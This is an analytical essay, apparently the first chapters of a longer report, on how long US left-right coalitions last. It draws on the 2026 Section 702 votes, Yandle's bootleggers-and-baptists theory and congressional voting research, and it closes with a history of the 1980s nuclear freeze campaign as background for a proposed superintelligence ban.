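# How long left-right coalitions against technologies and corporate power last, and what that predicts for a superintelligence ban

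## What a left-right coalition is and how to tell whether it lasted

On June 11, 2026, the US House of Representatives rejected a three-week extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198. Section 702 is the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that lets the government collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, including their exchanges with Americans. Nineteen Republicans joined 199 Democrats in voting no (Guldogan 2026, *US House rejects short-term extension of surveillance law*), and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

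Thomas Massie, a libertarian-minded Republican from Kentucky, and Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat from Washington State, were among the 218. They are near opposite ends of the House politically, but both object to the FBI searching Americans' messages without a warrant. A left-right coalition is an alliance of people or groups from opposing political camps who work together on one issue but disagree on most others. Americans have formed such coalitions against nuclear weapons, government surveillance, bank bailouts, genetically modified food and the power of the largest technology companies. Since 2025, another coalition has called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains.

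Truthout's *The “Unusual” Yet Ubiquitous Left-Right Alliance* collects news stories from 1985 to 2013 that call one left-right alliance after another "unusual" or "bizarre". In 1997 organized labor and Christian conservatives allied on a child tax credit. In 1999 Henry Hyde, an anti-abortion Republican, and Barney Frank, a liberal Democrat, worked to curb the government's power to seize property. The essay is advocacy, and the clippings were chosen to fit its argument, but there are enough of them to show that left and right ally fairly often. Many of the clippings concern a single vote, though, and give little evidence of whether the allies were still cooperating a year later.

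### How it differs from ordinary bipartisanship

American laws normally pass with votes from both parties. Curry and Lee (2026) found in *Congress as Problem Solver* that a typical law of the last half-century passed with the support of 77 senators and 78 percent of the House. Polarization has barely changed those figures. Votes from both Republicans and Democrats are therefore not enough to identify a left-right coalition.

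A left-right coalition differs from traditional bipartisanship in where the proposal starts. *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (Hurlburt and Polimedio, 2016), written for the Washington think tank New America, studies four American campaigns: for shorter prison sentences, for a smaller Pentagon budget, for action on climate change, and against the Common Core school standards. Hurlburt and Polimedio describe traditional bipartisanship as a process in which experts who present themselves as non-ideological take their research to moderates in both parties, and the result is a compromise. In what they call a transpartisan coalition, the proposal comes from the edges of the political spectrum. Each side adopts it as an expression of its own beliefs, and established centrists are often the last to support it. Sentencing reform brought together the Koch brothers, major donors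 on the right, and Van Jones, a prominent figure on the left, without requiring either to move toward the middle.

Members of such a coalition can want the same thing for different reasons. *Social movement coalitions*, a review by Van Dyke and Amos (2017), describes the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. The Farmers' Alliance feared big business in the East, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food led people to drink, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women's role in protecting the household. The historical study they cite found that these different reasons helped the coalition grow. Van Dyke and Amos think this applies mainly to loose alliances, because people who work together closely need more common ground.

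A blocking coalition can defeat a measure without agreeing on what should replace it. The 218 members who voted no in June are an example. Massie wanted privacy protections, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said his party would not negotiate until President Trump reversed his choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Hurlburt and Polimedio likewise found that the coalitions they studied had more power to disrupt existing policy than to build an alternative.

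A cause can also have many supporters in both parties without having a coalition. The Liberal Patriot's *How Issue Consensus Turns to Dust* draws on polling in which nearly three quarters of Republicans in 2006 wanted the government to do more to provide health insurance. By 2019 the figure was 40 percent, while Democrats' views had hardly changed. Voters in both parties had agreed in polls, but a coalition also needs an arrangement under which people on each side act together and would notice if the other side stopped.

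### Three strengths of alliance

The loosest arrangement is a shared statement, such as an open letter or a joint appearance. Each signer gives up very little and may represent nobody else. Between 2005 and 2009, environmental funders supported a small group of evangelical Christians who were building a movement they called Climate Care. Hurlburt and Polimedio write that when a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions gained support in Congress, the funders pushed the evangelicals to issue public statements that might sway conservative senators. Leading conservatives then asked evangelical leaders to silence their colleagues. The movement had not had time to win over ordinary churchgoers, so the leaders could comply without a backlash.

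A joint campaign with staff and money is a larger commitment than a joint letter. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) lists governance structures, staff roles and available resources among the conditions for a working coalition, and a letter requires none of them. The campaign to cut the Pentagon budget, which began in 2011, had some of these. Progressives, libertarians and Tea Party activists held a confidential retreat and agreed to argue only about the total, leaving aside which programs to cut and what to do with the savings. Defense spending then fell for four years. Members take credit for rallying the votes that kept it under limits Congress had already set, but it is hard to know how much of the fall they caused.

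Another sign of a coalition is that its members vote together repeatedly. Votes are harder to fake, because each legislator's name goes on a public record that a primary opponent can use. They also need no joint office or budget, so two legislators may vote alike for years with no campaign behind them. A single vote can mislead, however. For example, Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that before the June vote, the choice of Pulte had turned even ardent Democratic supporters of Section 702 against a short extension. By November, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), two senior Democrats on intelligence, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pressing for renewal before the new Congress met. Counting every Democratic no in June as a vote for privacy would have badly overestimated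 the coalition. Following the same legislators through several roll calls avoids that mistake.

### The rules every coalition has to work through

A majority of legislators can favor a measure and never get to vote on it. The majority party's leaders control what reaches the floor, and committee chairs control which bills get a hearing. Townhall's *Foreign Surveillance Vote Fails in House Despite Trump's Push for Extension* (2026) quotes Jayapal's claim, made on the day of the June vote, that a warrant requirement would pass if Republican leaders allowed a vote. They did not allow one, so the claim was not tested. House members can force a bill to the floor if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but majority-party members must defy their own leaders to sign. Leaders also choose the procedure. They brought up the June extension under suspension of the rules, which bars floor amendments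 and requires a two-thirds vote.

The main obstacle in the Senate is the filibuster. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, with exceptions chiefly for budget bills and nominations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 majority that month, which leaves them four votes short. A coalition that wants a new law therefore usually needs senators from both parties. Blocking one takes only 41 senators, who can each have a different reason.

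A sunset, a date on which a law expires unless Congress renews it, reverses this arithmetic, because the law's defenders have to assemble the votes and its critics only have to block renewal. In April 2026 the House voted 261 to 111 for a bill that extended Section 702 only until June 12, according to the roll-call database Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 515* (2026). But a sunset gives critics limited leverage. Collection under Section 702 did not stop in June, because existing court orders allow it until March 2027.

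Defenders of an expiring law can try to renew it by attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the annual defense authorization. A legislator who opposes the renewal must then accept it or vote against the whole bill. In November 2026 Warner said that attaching Section 702 to something larger was the only way to renew it that year, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. More than two dozen civil liberties and other groups asked congressional leaders to keep it out of such bills. Reformers can also attach their proposals to must-pass bills when leaders refuse them a separate vote, so the tactic favors whichever side has allies among the negotiators.

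Coalitions that fail in Washington often turn to the states. In about half the states, citizens can petition to put a proposed law or constitutional amendment on the ballot, where voters decide instead of party leaders. But the industry that stands to lose can then run an expensive advertising campaign against the measure.

Congress can undo a victory in a state through preemption, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law written as a "floor" lets states keep stricter rules. One written as a "ceiling" does not, so a mild federal law can override a strong state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a current dispute over preemption, in which the sponsors of a federal AI bill are rewriting it as a floor. It also covers a dispute over whether the executive branch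 can preempt state laws without a statute. EPIC, a privacy organization, argues that it cannot.

Enforcement comes last. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, but agencies and the Justice Department choose which cases to bring, and courts seldom order them to bring more. Officials can also miss deadlines set by law. Federal law gave two senior officials until September 13, 2026, to declassify a court ruling on Section 702 or publish a summary of it. Six weeks later they had done neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

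### Two questions and four fates

A coalition lasted if it stayed together across a change of president. Whether it got what it asked for is a separate question, since a coalition can do either without the other. Van Dyke and Amos also treat longevity and success as separate subjects.

A change of president is a hard test for a left-right coalition because people distrust the executive more easily when their party is out of power. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Donald Trump and Kash Patel both called for major reforms to Section 702 during the 2024 campaign. Once they held office, and Patel ran the FBI, the administration maintained that the problems were over. When the presidency passes from one party to the other, a coalition has held if its members in the new president's party still make the same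 demand through signatures, budgets or votes. If a coalition began and ended under one president, we can't know whether it would have survived such a change.

Judging a coalition's success means comparing its original demand with the final law. Some loss is normal. Curry and Lee traced 152 cases in which a majority party in Congress turned one of its own priorities into law, and in 54 percent of them the party had first backed down on contentious parts. A coalition outside Congress can hardly expect to do better. Such concessions differ from a weaker substitute, which is a milder measure, often backed by the affected industry, that replaces what the coalition asked for. A substitute lets legislators say they have acted while the practice the coalition objected to continues largely unchanged. Telling a substitute from an honest compromise takes judgment, and people inside the coalition often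 disagree about which one they got.

Most left-right coalitions have one of four outcomes. One is survival, which means that members from both camps still press the same demand after the presidency changes parties. Among the campaigns that Hurlburt and Polimedio studied, sentencing reform came closest to this. Its supporters worked in the states for a decade or more, and one of its major funders counts new sentencing laws in 31 of them. Hurlburt and Polimedio's evidence relies heavily on interviews with people who built these alliances, so it may somewhat overstate the successes.

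A coalition is captured when its cause becomes identified with one party and the other party's supporters leave. In 2008 both presidential candidates and the sitting president wanted to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. By 2016 the parties were clearly divided on the issue, and the human rights groups that had sought backing from both had lost support among Republicans.

In the remaining two fates, the coalition gets a weaker substitute for what it wanted, or it dissolves and its members stop working together. The campaign against Common Core met both fates. It pressured seven state legislatures into overturning or suspending the standards, but the opponents had not agreed on an alternative, and several states adopted replacements that both sides recognized as nearly the same. Hurlburt and Polimedio found no lasting organization among the opponents, or even relationships across party lines.

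The left-right campaign to cut the Pentagon budget lost on its own issue. After 2014, with the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, defense hawks restored much of the money through accounts outside the regular budget. But people who had met through the campaign went on to work together on Syria, surveillance and prisons. A coalition can also win passage of a law that the executive branch then declines to enforce. Whether that coalition got what it asked for depends on whether the company or agency it targeted ever had to change what it was doing, which a roll call doesn't show.

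## Why such coalitions form and why they break

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that some businesses were afraid he would get rid of costly rules that applied to them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why a business might want to keep such a rule, and why people with no interest in the business's profits might want it too.

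### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

Each group supplies something the other lacks. In Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to cite publicly when they vote for a law both groups want, and the bootleggers offer some of their expected profits, which politicians can take in private. The two groups never have to meet, and meeting might embarrass the Baptists. Unlike the members of a left-right coalition, they don't need to coordinate, because they lobby the same legislators.

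Who gains depends on how legislators word the rule. A ban on Sunday sales sends customers to the bootleggers and deprives bar owners of a day's trade. A ban on Sunday drinking would take those customers away from the bootleggers, so they would not support it, though Baptists might. With a sales ban, the Baptists get their law and will complain if a bar opens anyway, so the bootleggers don't have to watch their competitors themselves. Regulators gain too, because a rule that closes every bar is easy to administer. Yandle argued that regulators try to limit their mistakes, the burden of enforcement and anger from legislators.

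The 1977 Clean Air Act is Yandle's best real example. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes pollution from the smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did interests tied to high-sulfur coal from the eastern states, because a power company that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to switch to cleaner western coal.

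In 2014 Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith, also an economist, published *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which describes four ways the two groups can work, including covert, cooperative and coordinated strategies. The examples here come from a review of the book by Sloboda (2017). In a covert strategy, a business makes the moral argument itself, without any Baptists, as when an industry asks for trade restrictions to protect consumers from poor-quality imports. In a cooperative strategy, the groups campaign together, as large retailers, insurers, unions and health-care activists did for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In a coordinated strategy, a politician assembles the alliance, as President Clinton did when he brought the housing industry and home-ownership activists together to press for changes in lending standards.

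Reviewers describe the remaining strategy, non-cooperation, differently. According to Carolina Journal, the two groups pursue similar ends without working together, which fits the Sunday closing laws. Sloboda describes a split inside one group, for example when firms with a new technology side with activists against older competitors. Sloboda's version is probably more useful for studying campaigns against an industry, since firms in an industry seldom share a single interest.

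Smith and Yandle also argue that a vague goal gives business more room to shape the law. Supporters of health reform agreed on wider coverage and lower costs but left the means open, and the industry, they say, filled in the details. Their book is a libertarian critique of regulation, and defenders of the health law would dispute that account. Still, this is a plausible way for weaker substitutes to arise, because a campaign creates pressure to act and a company can respond by drafting a version it finds acceptable.

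The obvious objection is that the label fits almost any regulation. Opponents of a higher minimum wage include employers who would rather pay less and economists who sincerely believe it would put poor people out of work. Its supporters include unions with wages to protect and people who care about the poor. Both sides have Baptists and bootleggers, so finding a pair of them doesn't explain which side won. Yandle wrote in 1999 that the pairs were everywhere, and a summary of the 2014 book from its publisher, the Cato Institute, quotes Smith and Yandle's conclusion that everyone is a little of each. They offered these observations as support for the theory, but a theory that fits every case is harder to test.

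A company can also benefit from a regulation without having influenced it. Yandle called his idea a footnote to the work of George Stigler, an economist who argued that industries obtain the regulation they want. ProMarket (2021) faults Stigler for treating an industry's benefit from a policy as a kind of proof that the industry had influenced it. Yandle's story of the northern spotted owl has the same weakness. In the early 1990s, protection of the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and drove up lumber prices. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres to comply with the rules, reported first-quarter earnings up 81 percent. Weyerhaeuser clearly gained, but that doesn't show that it had asked for the restrictions or that they would have been milder without its involvement. It is easy to accuse any company that asks for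 regulation, including an AI company, of shaping the rules for its own gain, but proving it takes lobbying records, drafts or testimony.

Yandle's account helps to explain why some alliances end. A business supports a rule only while it profits from it, and Yandle lists changes that can end the profit, such as a new technology, a shift in population or a jump in energy prices. Regulated trucking routes became a burden when fuel prices rose, because the rules still sent trucks the long way round or home empty. In such a case the business, Yandle's "bootlegger", leaves the alliance even though the "Baptist's" moral argument is as strong as before.

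### Ends against the middle

Legislators sometimes vote the same way even though they want opposite laws, unlike Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, who want the same law. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Ends Against the Middle* (2023) describes a House vote in early 2019 on a spending bill to prevent a government shutdown. Republicans voted no because the bill had no money for a border wall. Some of the most liberal Democrats also voted no, because it did not cut funding for border detention facilities enough.

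Votes like this confuse the usual statistical methods for placing legislators on a line from left to right. In a common version, the probability that a member votes yes is

Pr(yes) = Λ(β(x − α))

where x is the member's position on the line, α and β describe the bill, and Λ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. As x moves from left to right, the probability can only rise or only fall. It cannot be low at both ends and high in the middle. A left-wing Democrat who often votes no alongside Republicans therefore comes out looking like a moderate. This happened to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on her party's left, and to three of her allies.

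Duck-Mayr and Montgomery used a model in which each bill has a point on the left-right line where support for it peaks. Members are less likely to vote yes the further they are from that point in either direction. A member may vote no because the bill is too far left or because it is too far right, and the model adds the probabilities of the two. In one illustration, a member at the peak votes yes about 73 percent of the time, and a member two units away on either side does so about 29 percent of the time.

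Applied to 438 members and 846 roll calls from the House of 2019–2021, the model placed Ocasio-Cortez and her allies at the far left, where their public positions suggest they belong. Nearly 17 percent of the roll calls in that House fit a pattern the standard method could not represent. Across both chambers from 2007 to 2021, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

The model behind those figures can identify when the two ends voted alike but not why, so the figures are not a count of left-right coalitions. Massie and Jayapal, who agree about warrants, could produce the same voting pattern as the border bill's opponents, who wanted opposite things. Their speeches help distinguish the two cases, as does a vote on a replacement bill, because people with opposite aims will disagree on it.

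A small group at one end of the political spectrum can stop a bill. Suppose the majority party holds 220 of the 435 seats in the House, every member votes, and all 215 members of the minority oppose the bill. The bill needs 218 votes, so it still passes if two majority members defect but fails if three do.

Suppose the three defectors write their own bill. The majority's leaders have no reason to schedule it. A discharge petition needs 218 signatures, which the defectors would have if all 215 members of the minority signed. But the minority voted no because it wanted to move policy in the other direction, so it won't sign. The three can therefore defeat their party's bill but can't get a vote on their own. Even when both ends want the same thing, they usually have too few members to pass it. Forty members on the right and 60 on the left would be 118 short of a majority.

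Defections of this kind seldom decide a recorded vote. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis 2026) covers the House from the late 1880s to 2022. Fowler and Lewis define a protest vote as a no vote by a majority-party member who prefers the bill to current law, when at least 90 percent of the party votes yes. They estimate an average of three protest votes on each of the roughly 27 percent of bills where such votes were possible. They found only two cases in which protest votes changed the result.

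That finding makes the three defectors look less powerful than the arithmetic suggests, but it probably understates their influence. Leaders count votes in advance. If they expect to lose, they can change the bill or keep it off the floor, and a bill kept off the floor leaves no roll call to study. Fowler and Lewis also set aside members who oppose a bill because they actually prefer current law, and those members can defeat it just as easily.

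### Presidents and party cues

Neither account gives ordinary voters much of a role. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that voters don't appear in Yandle's 1983 article. Both accounts also take people's positions as given, so they explain who might join an alliance better than why a member would drop a position held a year earlier. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who served in several administrations, offers one clue in its finding that the winning moral arguments can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

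In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties divided more sharply over items on the president's agenda, even when the subject had little left-right content. Lee's explanation is that the president's party shares the credit when he wins, which gives the other party a reason to oppose him. A president who endorses a cause can therefore reduce its support in the other party.

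Votes on war show how this can affect a left-right coalition. *Foreign policy free agents* (Homan and Lantis, 2022) studies House members on the far left and far right who worked together to limit presidents' use of the military. The table gives the votes in favor of four resolutions to withdraw American forces.

| Resolution | President | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
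| Afghanistan, 2010 | Obama | 5 | 60 | Failed, 65–356 |
| Afghanistan, March 2011 | Obama | 8 | 85 | Failed, 93–321 |
| Libya, June 2011 | Obama | 87 | 61 | Failed, 148–265 |
| Yemen, February 2019 | Trump | 18 | 230 | Passed, 248–177 |

Under Obama, 87 Republicans voted to leave Libya. Under Trump, only 18 voted to end American involvement in Yemen, and three supported a resolution in January 2020 against hostilities with Iran. Democrats moved the other way. The comparison is rough, because these were different wars and the House had many new members by 2019, but it fits Lee's finding. Most of the support seems to have depended on who was president, though a smaller group in each party was willing to vote against its own president.

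Homan and Lantis tried to predict who belongs to that group. They combined two scores based on members' past votes, one for how far left or right a member is and one they interpret as hostility to the party establishment. Members closer to −2 on the combined index are more likely to break away. Democrats who supported the Libya resolution averaged −0.625, against −0.328 for Democrats who opposed it. For Republicans, the averages were −0.664 and −0.293.

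Those gaps are large, but the evidence is preliminary. Homan and Lantis call their work a plausibility probe, and they chose a few prominent votes to study. Their scores also come from roll calls, so they are partly using rebellious voting to predict rebellious voting. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery showed that the left-right scale on which half of the index is based can place left-wing rebels among the moderates.

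The Libya episode also shows how party leaders can break up such an alliance by offering a weaker substitute, even when no industry is involved and no one has changed their mind about the war. Dennis Kucinich, an antiwar Democrat from Ohio, introduced the resolution to withdraw US forces, and it gained so much Republican support that John Boehner, the Republican Speaker, postponed the vote. Boehner then offered his own resolution, which rebuked Obama and demanded answers within 14 days but left the forces where they were. It passed by 268 to 145, with Kucinich among those in favor, while Kucinich's resolution failed. Boehner's version let Republicans who were angry with Obama show it without ordering a withdrawal.

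Voters tend to follow politicians too. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent in a campaign, so it can show which changed first, a person's view of the policy or their choice of candidate. When George W. Bush and Al Gore argued in 2000 over investing Social Security money in the stock market, few voters switched to the candidate who shared their view. Many more kept their candidate and adopted his policy. Lenz found the same pattern in other cases.

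*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, tested this with a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters which side is theirs. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Barber and Pope could truthfully tell some people that he favored the liberal policy and others that he favored the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was his. Strong Republicans, people who called themselves conservative, and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so.

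Together, these findings suggest how partisan capture can happen without any new argument about the policy itself. A president or another party leader takes a side, which gives legislators in both parties a reason to line up for or against him. Their supporters learn from the dispute which position belongs to their party. A legislator who stays with the coalition then has to explain that choice to primary voters, who may have had no opinion a year before.

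Arguments can still persuade some voters when their party's leader takes the other side. In a survey experiment published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Some participants read a message and learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. People seemed to add the two influences together instead of ignoring the message. A campaign that loses a party's leader can therefore still persuade some of that party's voters, though it may lose more of them to the leader than it wins back. The experiment measured opinions in a survey, and a legislator facing a primary has more to lose by defying the leader.

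Left-right coalitions might offset some of this because their variety can give them more influence over legislators. Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of lobbying on American social policy, argues that interest groups gain influence by working with partners unlike themselves. Legislators have trouble judging how much support a proposal has, and an endorsement from groups that normally disagree suggests that the support is broad. But a proposal with wide appeal also attracts varied partners more easily, so it's hard to know how much the partners themselves contributed. Such an endorsement should also carry less weight once a party leader has attacked the cause, because legislators then have a better guide to how their own voters will react.

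### What to look for in a real coalition

If Yandle is right, campaigns with a business ally should get laws passed more often than campaigns with only moral supporters. A Cato Institute article on his theory makes a stronger claim, that either group can succeed alone but the bootleggers (businesses) are more likely to than the Baptists (moral supporters). To test this fairly, a researcher has to identify the business before the outcome is known and show that it asked for the rule. The final text should then differ from the campaign's demands in ways the business requested. A strong law with no such ally behind it would count against Yandle, as would a business that kept paying to support a rule after the rule stopped being profitable.

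The vote arithmetic in the House suggests that these coalitions should be better at blocking bills than at passing them, and should do best when the majority is narrow. The vote after a victory is better evidence of whether left and right shared an aim than the victory itself. They should vote together again if they did, and split as soon as somebody offers a replacement if their aims were opposed.

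Lee's and Lenz's findings imply that legislators should divide by party soon after a president takes a side, and that voters should then follow them. If voters left the coalition first, while their leaders were still undecided or supportive, party cues would be a poor explanation. Legislators who served under presidents of both parties offer a useful test. Those with a record of defying their leaders should be the last to leave, if Homan and Lantis are right. An issue that no president cares about should stay bipartisan longer, though leaders will also have less reason to bring it to a vote.

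The accounts disagree most clearly about a coalition that a wealthy business supports and a president later opposes. Yandle's reasoning suggests that the business will keep paying for support in both parties as long as the rule is worth having. Lee's evidence suggests that much of the president's party will leave the coalition anyway.

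## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980–1987

Ronald Reagan rejected the nuclear freeze as soon as it reached Congress in March 1982, and he was still president when the campaign merged with another peace group in 1987. The freeze had enormous public support, so its history shows how much popularity can achieve when the president is opposed. The alliance never faced a change of party in the White House after the campaign went national.

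Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, proposed the freeze to a meeting of peace activists in December 1979. Groups such as the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, most Americans would agree. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980.

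### What a freeze would have stopped

Forsberg wanted a mutual, verifiable freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In her version, as the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes it, the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, testing and assembling warheads, and testing, building or deploying missiles to carry them. They would also add no nuclear bombers. Each could repair its existing weapons, or replace them with the same type, until the two governments agreed on reductions. The United States would have had to give up the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, along with the B-1 and Stealth bombers, the Trident II submarine missile, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles planned for Western Europe.

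Supporters argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would lose by halting. They worried most about new missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them first in a crisis. They thought that without flight tests, both governments would gradually lose confidence that such an attack could work.

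Reagan said the Soviet Union had a definite margin of superiority, which a freeze would make permanent. Soviet missiles were also newer, so American ones would age sooner. Some critics who accepted that the forces were equal still objected that a freeze would leave vulnerable missiles in place on both sides and allow Soviet air defenses to keep improving against a fixed American bomber force.

Verification was probably the weakest part of the plan. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) explained that the United States and the Soviet Union could each observe the other's missile deployments and full flight tests from a distance. Production was much harder to monitor, and the Soviet government had often resisted inspections on its territory. Forsberg's supporters replied that earlier arms talks had already settled many of the details, and that a ban on everything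 is easier to define than a ban with exceptions.

### From town votes to state ballots

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organizations, then the general public, before entering elections. But activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait. Randy Kehler, a pacifist who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft, helped put a freeze question on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, according to Wittner.

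Reagan carried 33 communities in the area the same day, and the freeze won in 30 of them, according to Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, drawing on the campaign's history. Town totals don't show how individuals voted, and Reagan could carry a town with less than half the vote because a third candidate was running. But wherever both he and the freeze won a majority, some people must have voted for both.

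The national campaign tried hard to look respectable. Its organizers turned down office space from East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people marched in New York in the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn, a freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which held about a third of the American electorate. Voters approved it in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the localities.

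National polls were just as favorable. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent in favor and 18 percent against. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 that averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against. Reagan had spent those months attacking the freeze, but his opposition had not yet reduced overall public support much. With only a fifth of Americans against it, many of his own voters must have been in favor.

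However, the AP/NBC poll's 74-to-18 result was for a verifiable freeze by both countries, which sets aside the objection that the Soviet Union would cheat. California voters heard that objection at length, including in a television advertisement in which the actor Charlton Heston said that the Soviet Union would not honor a freeze and that nobody could verify one. The California measure, Proposition 12, passed by only 52 percent to 48, even though its supporters spent about $2 million on advertising. That margin was far smaller than the poll's, though Heston's argument may not account for the whole difference, because California voters aren't a national sample and they also elected a Republican senator that day. Many opinions about the freeze were also new, and new opinions are often easy to change. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 had found that 43 percent of people didn't know about the campaign.

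### A resolution that changed no weapons program

On March 10, 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Republican, introduced the same text in the House. The resolution was already looser than Forsberg's proposal, because it called on the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, while Forsberg wanted them to stop.

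Senators Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, soon offered a rival resolution. It also called for a freeze, but only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. Reagan endorsed it, which let him support a freeze in principle while continuing to build the weapons Forsberg wanted to stop. An aide to the White House chief of staff argued that adopting the language of the freeze was the only way to win over a significant part of the movement.

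The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an immediate freeze in June. Seven Republicans voted for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. The White House paid little attention until days before the August floor vote, when it called or wrote to almost every undecided member, according to the Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The House voted by a two-vote margin to replace the committee's text with one from William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, that put arms reductions first. After the November elections, freeze supporters claimed a gain of 20 to 30 seats and tried again.

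| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 1982 | House | Replace an immediate freeze with reductions first | Passed, 204–202 |
| May 4, 1983 | House | Cancel any freeze that reductions do not follow in time | Passed, 221–203 |
| May 4, 1983 | House | Approve the amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278–149 |
| July 20, 1983 | House | Remove money to buy the MX missile | Failed, 207–220 |
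| October 31, 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58–40 |

In 1983 the House debated the freeze resolution for 42 hours. Henry Hyde, the anti-abortion Republican from Illinois, led the opposition, and much of the argument was about whether the resolution would bind the president. Robert Mackay reported at the time, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, that Hyde teased Clement Zablocki, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, for trying to treat it as both binding and nonbinding. Opponents lacked the votes to defeat the resolution, so they attached many amendments to it. The most important one canceled the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not follow it with arms reductions within a reasonable period, which the negotiators would set.

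Another clause weakened the resolution even more. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernizing and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. The resolution also protected replacement weapons, safety improvements, and new aircraft or missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Kennedy's allies claimed victory, pointing out that the freeze still came before the reductions. Bob Michel, the House Republican leader, also claimed victory, saying that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." In a statement the next day, Reagan welcomed the cancellation amendment but still refused to support the resolution (Reagan Library, 1983).

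Both parties split over the freeze, though unevenly. In August 1982 the winning side had 204 votes but Republicans held fewer than 200 seats, so some Democrats must have voted with Reagan. In May 1983, 278 members voted for the freeze. The House had 269 Democrats, and at least one of them, William Lipinski of Chicago, voted no, so at least ten Republicans must have voted yes. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the opponents as mainly Republican, and Lipinski was the only clear exception to a party-line vote in the Illinois delegation. In the Senate, where Republicans had 55 seats, at least three Democrats helped set the freeze aside.

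Even the original text would not have stopped any weapons. It told the president what to negotiate, but it withheld no money if he declined, and it depended on Soviet agreement. A legislator could therefore vote for both the freeze and the missiles it was supposed to prevent. On May 24, less than three weeks after passing the resolution, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel that had endorsed the MX missile. In July the House refused to remove the money for buying the MX, with only 207 members voting to remove it, compared with 278 who had voted for the freeze (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*). Even allowing for absences, at least 60 members must have supported both the freeze and the MX.

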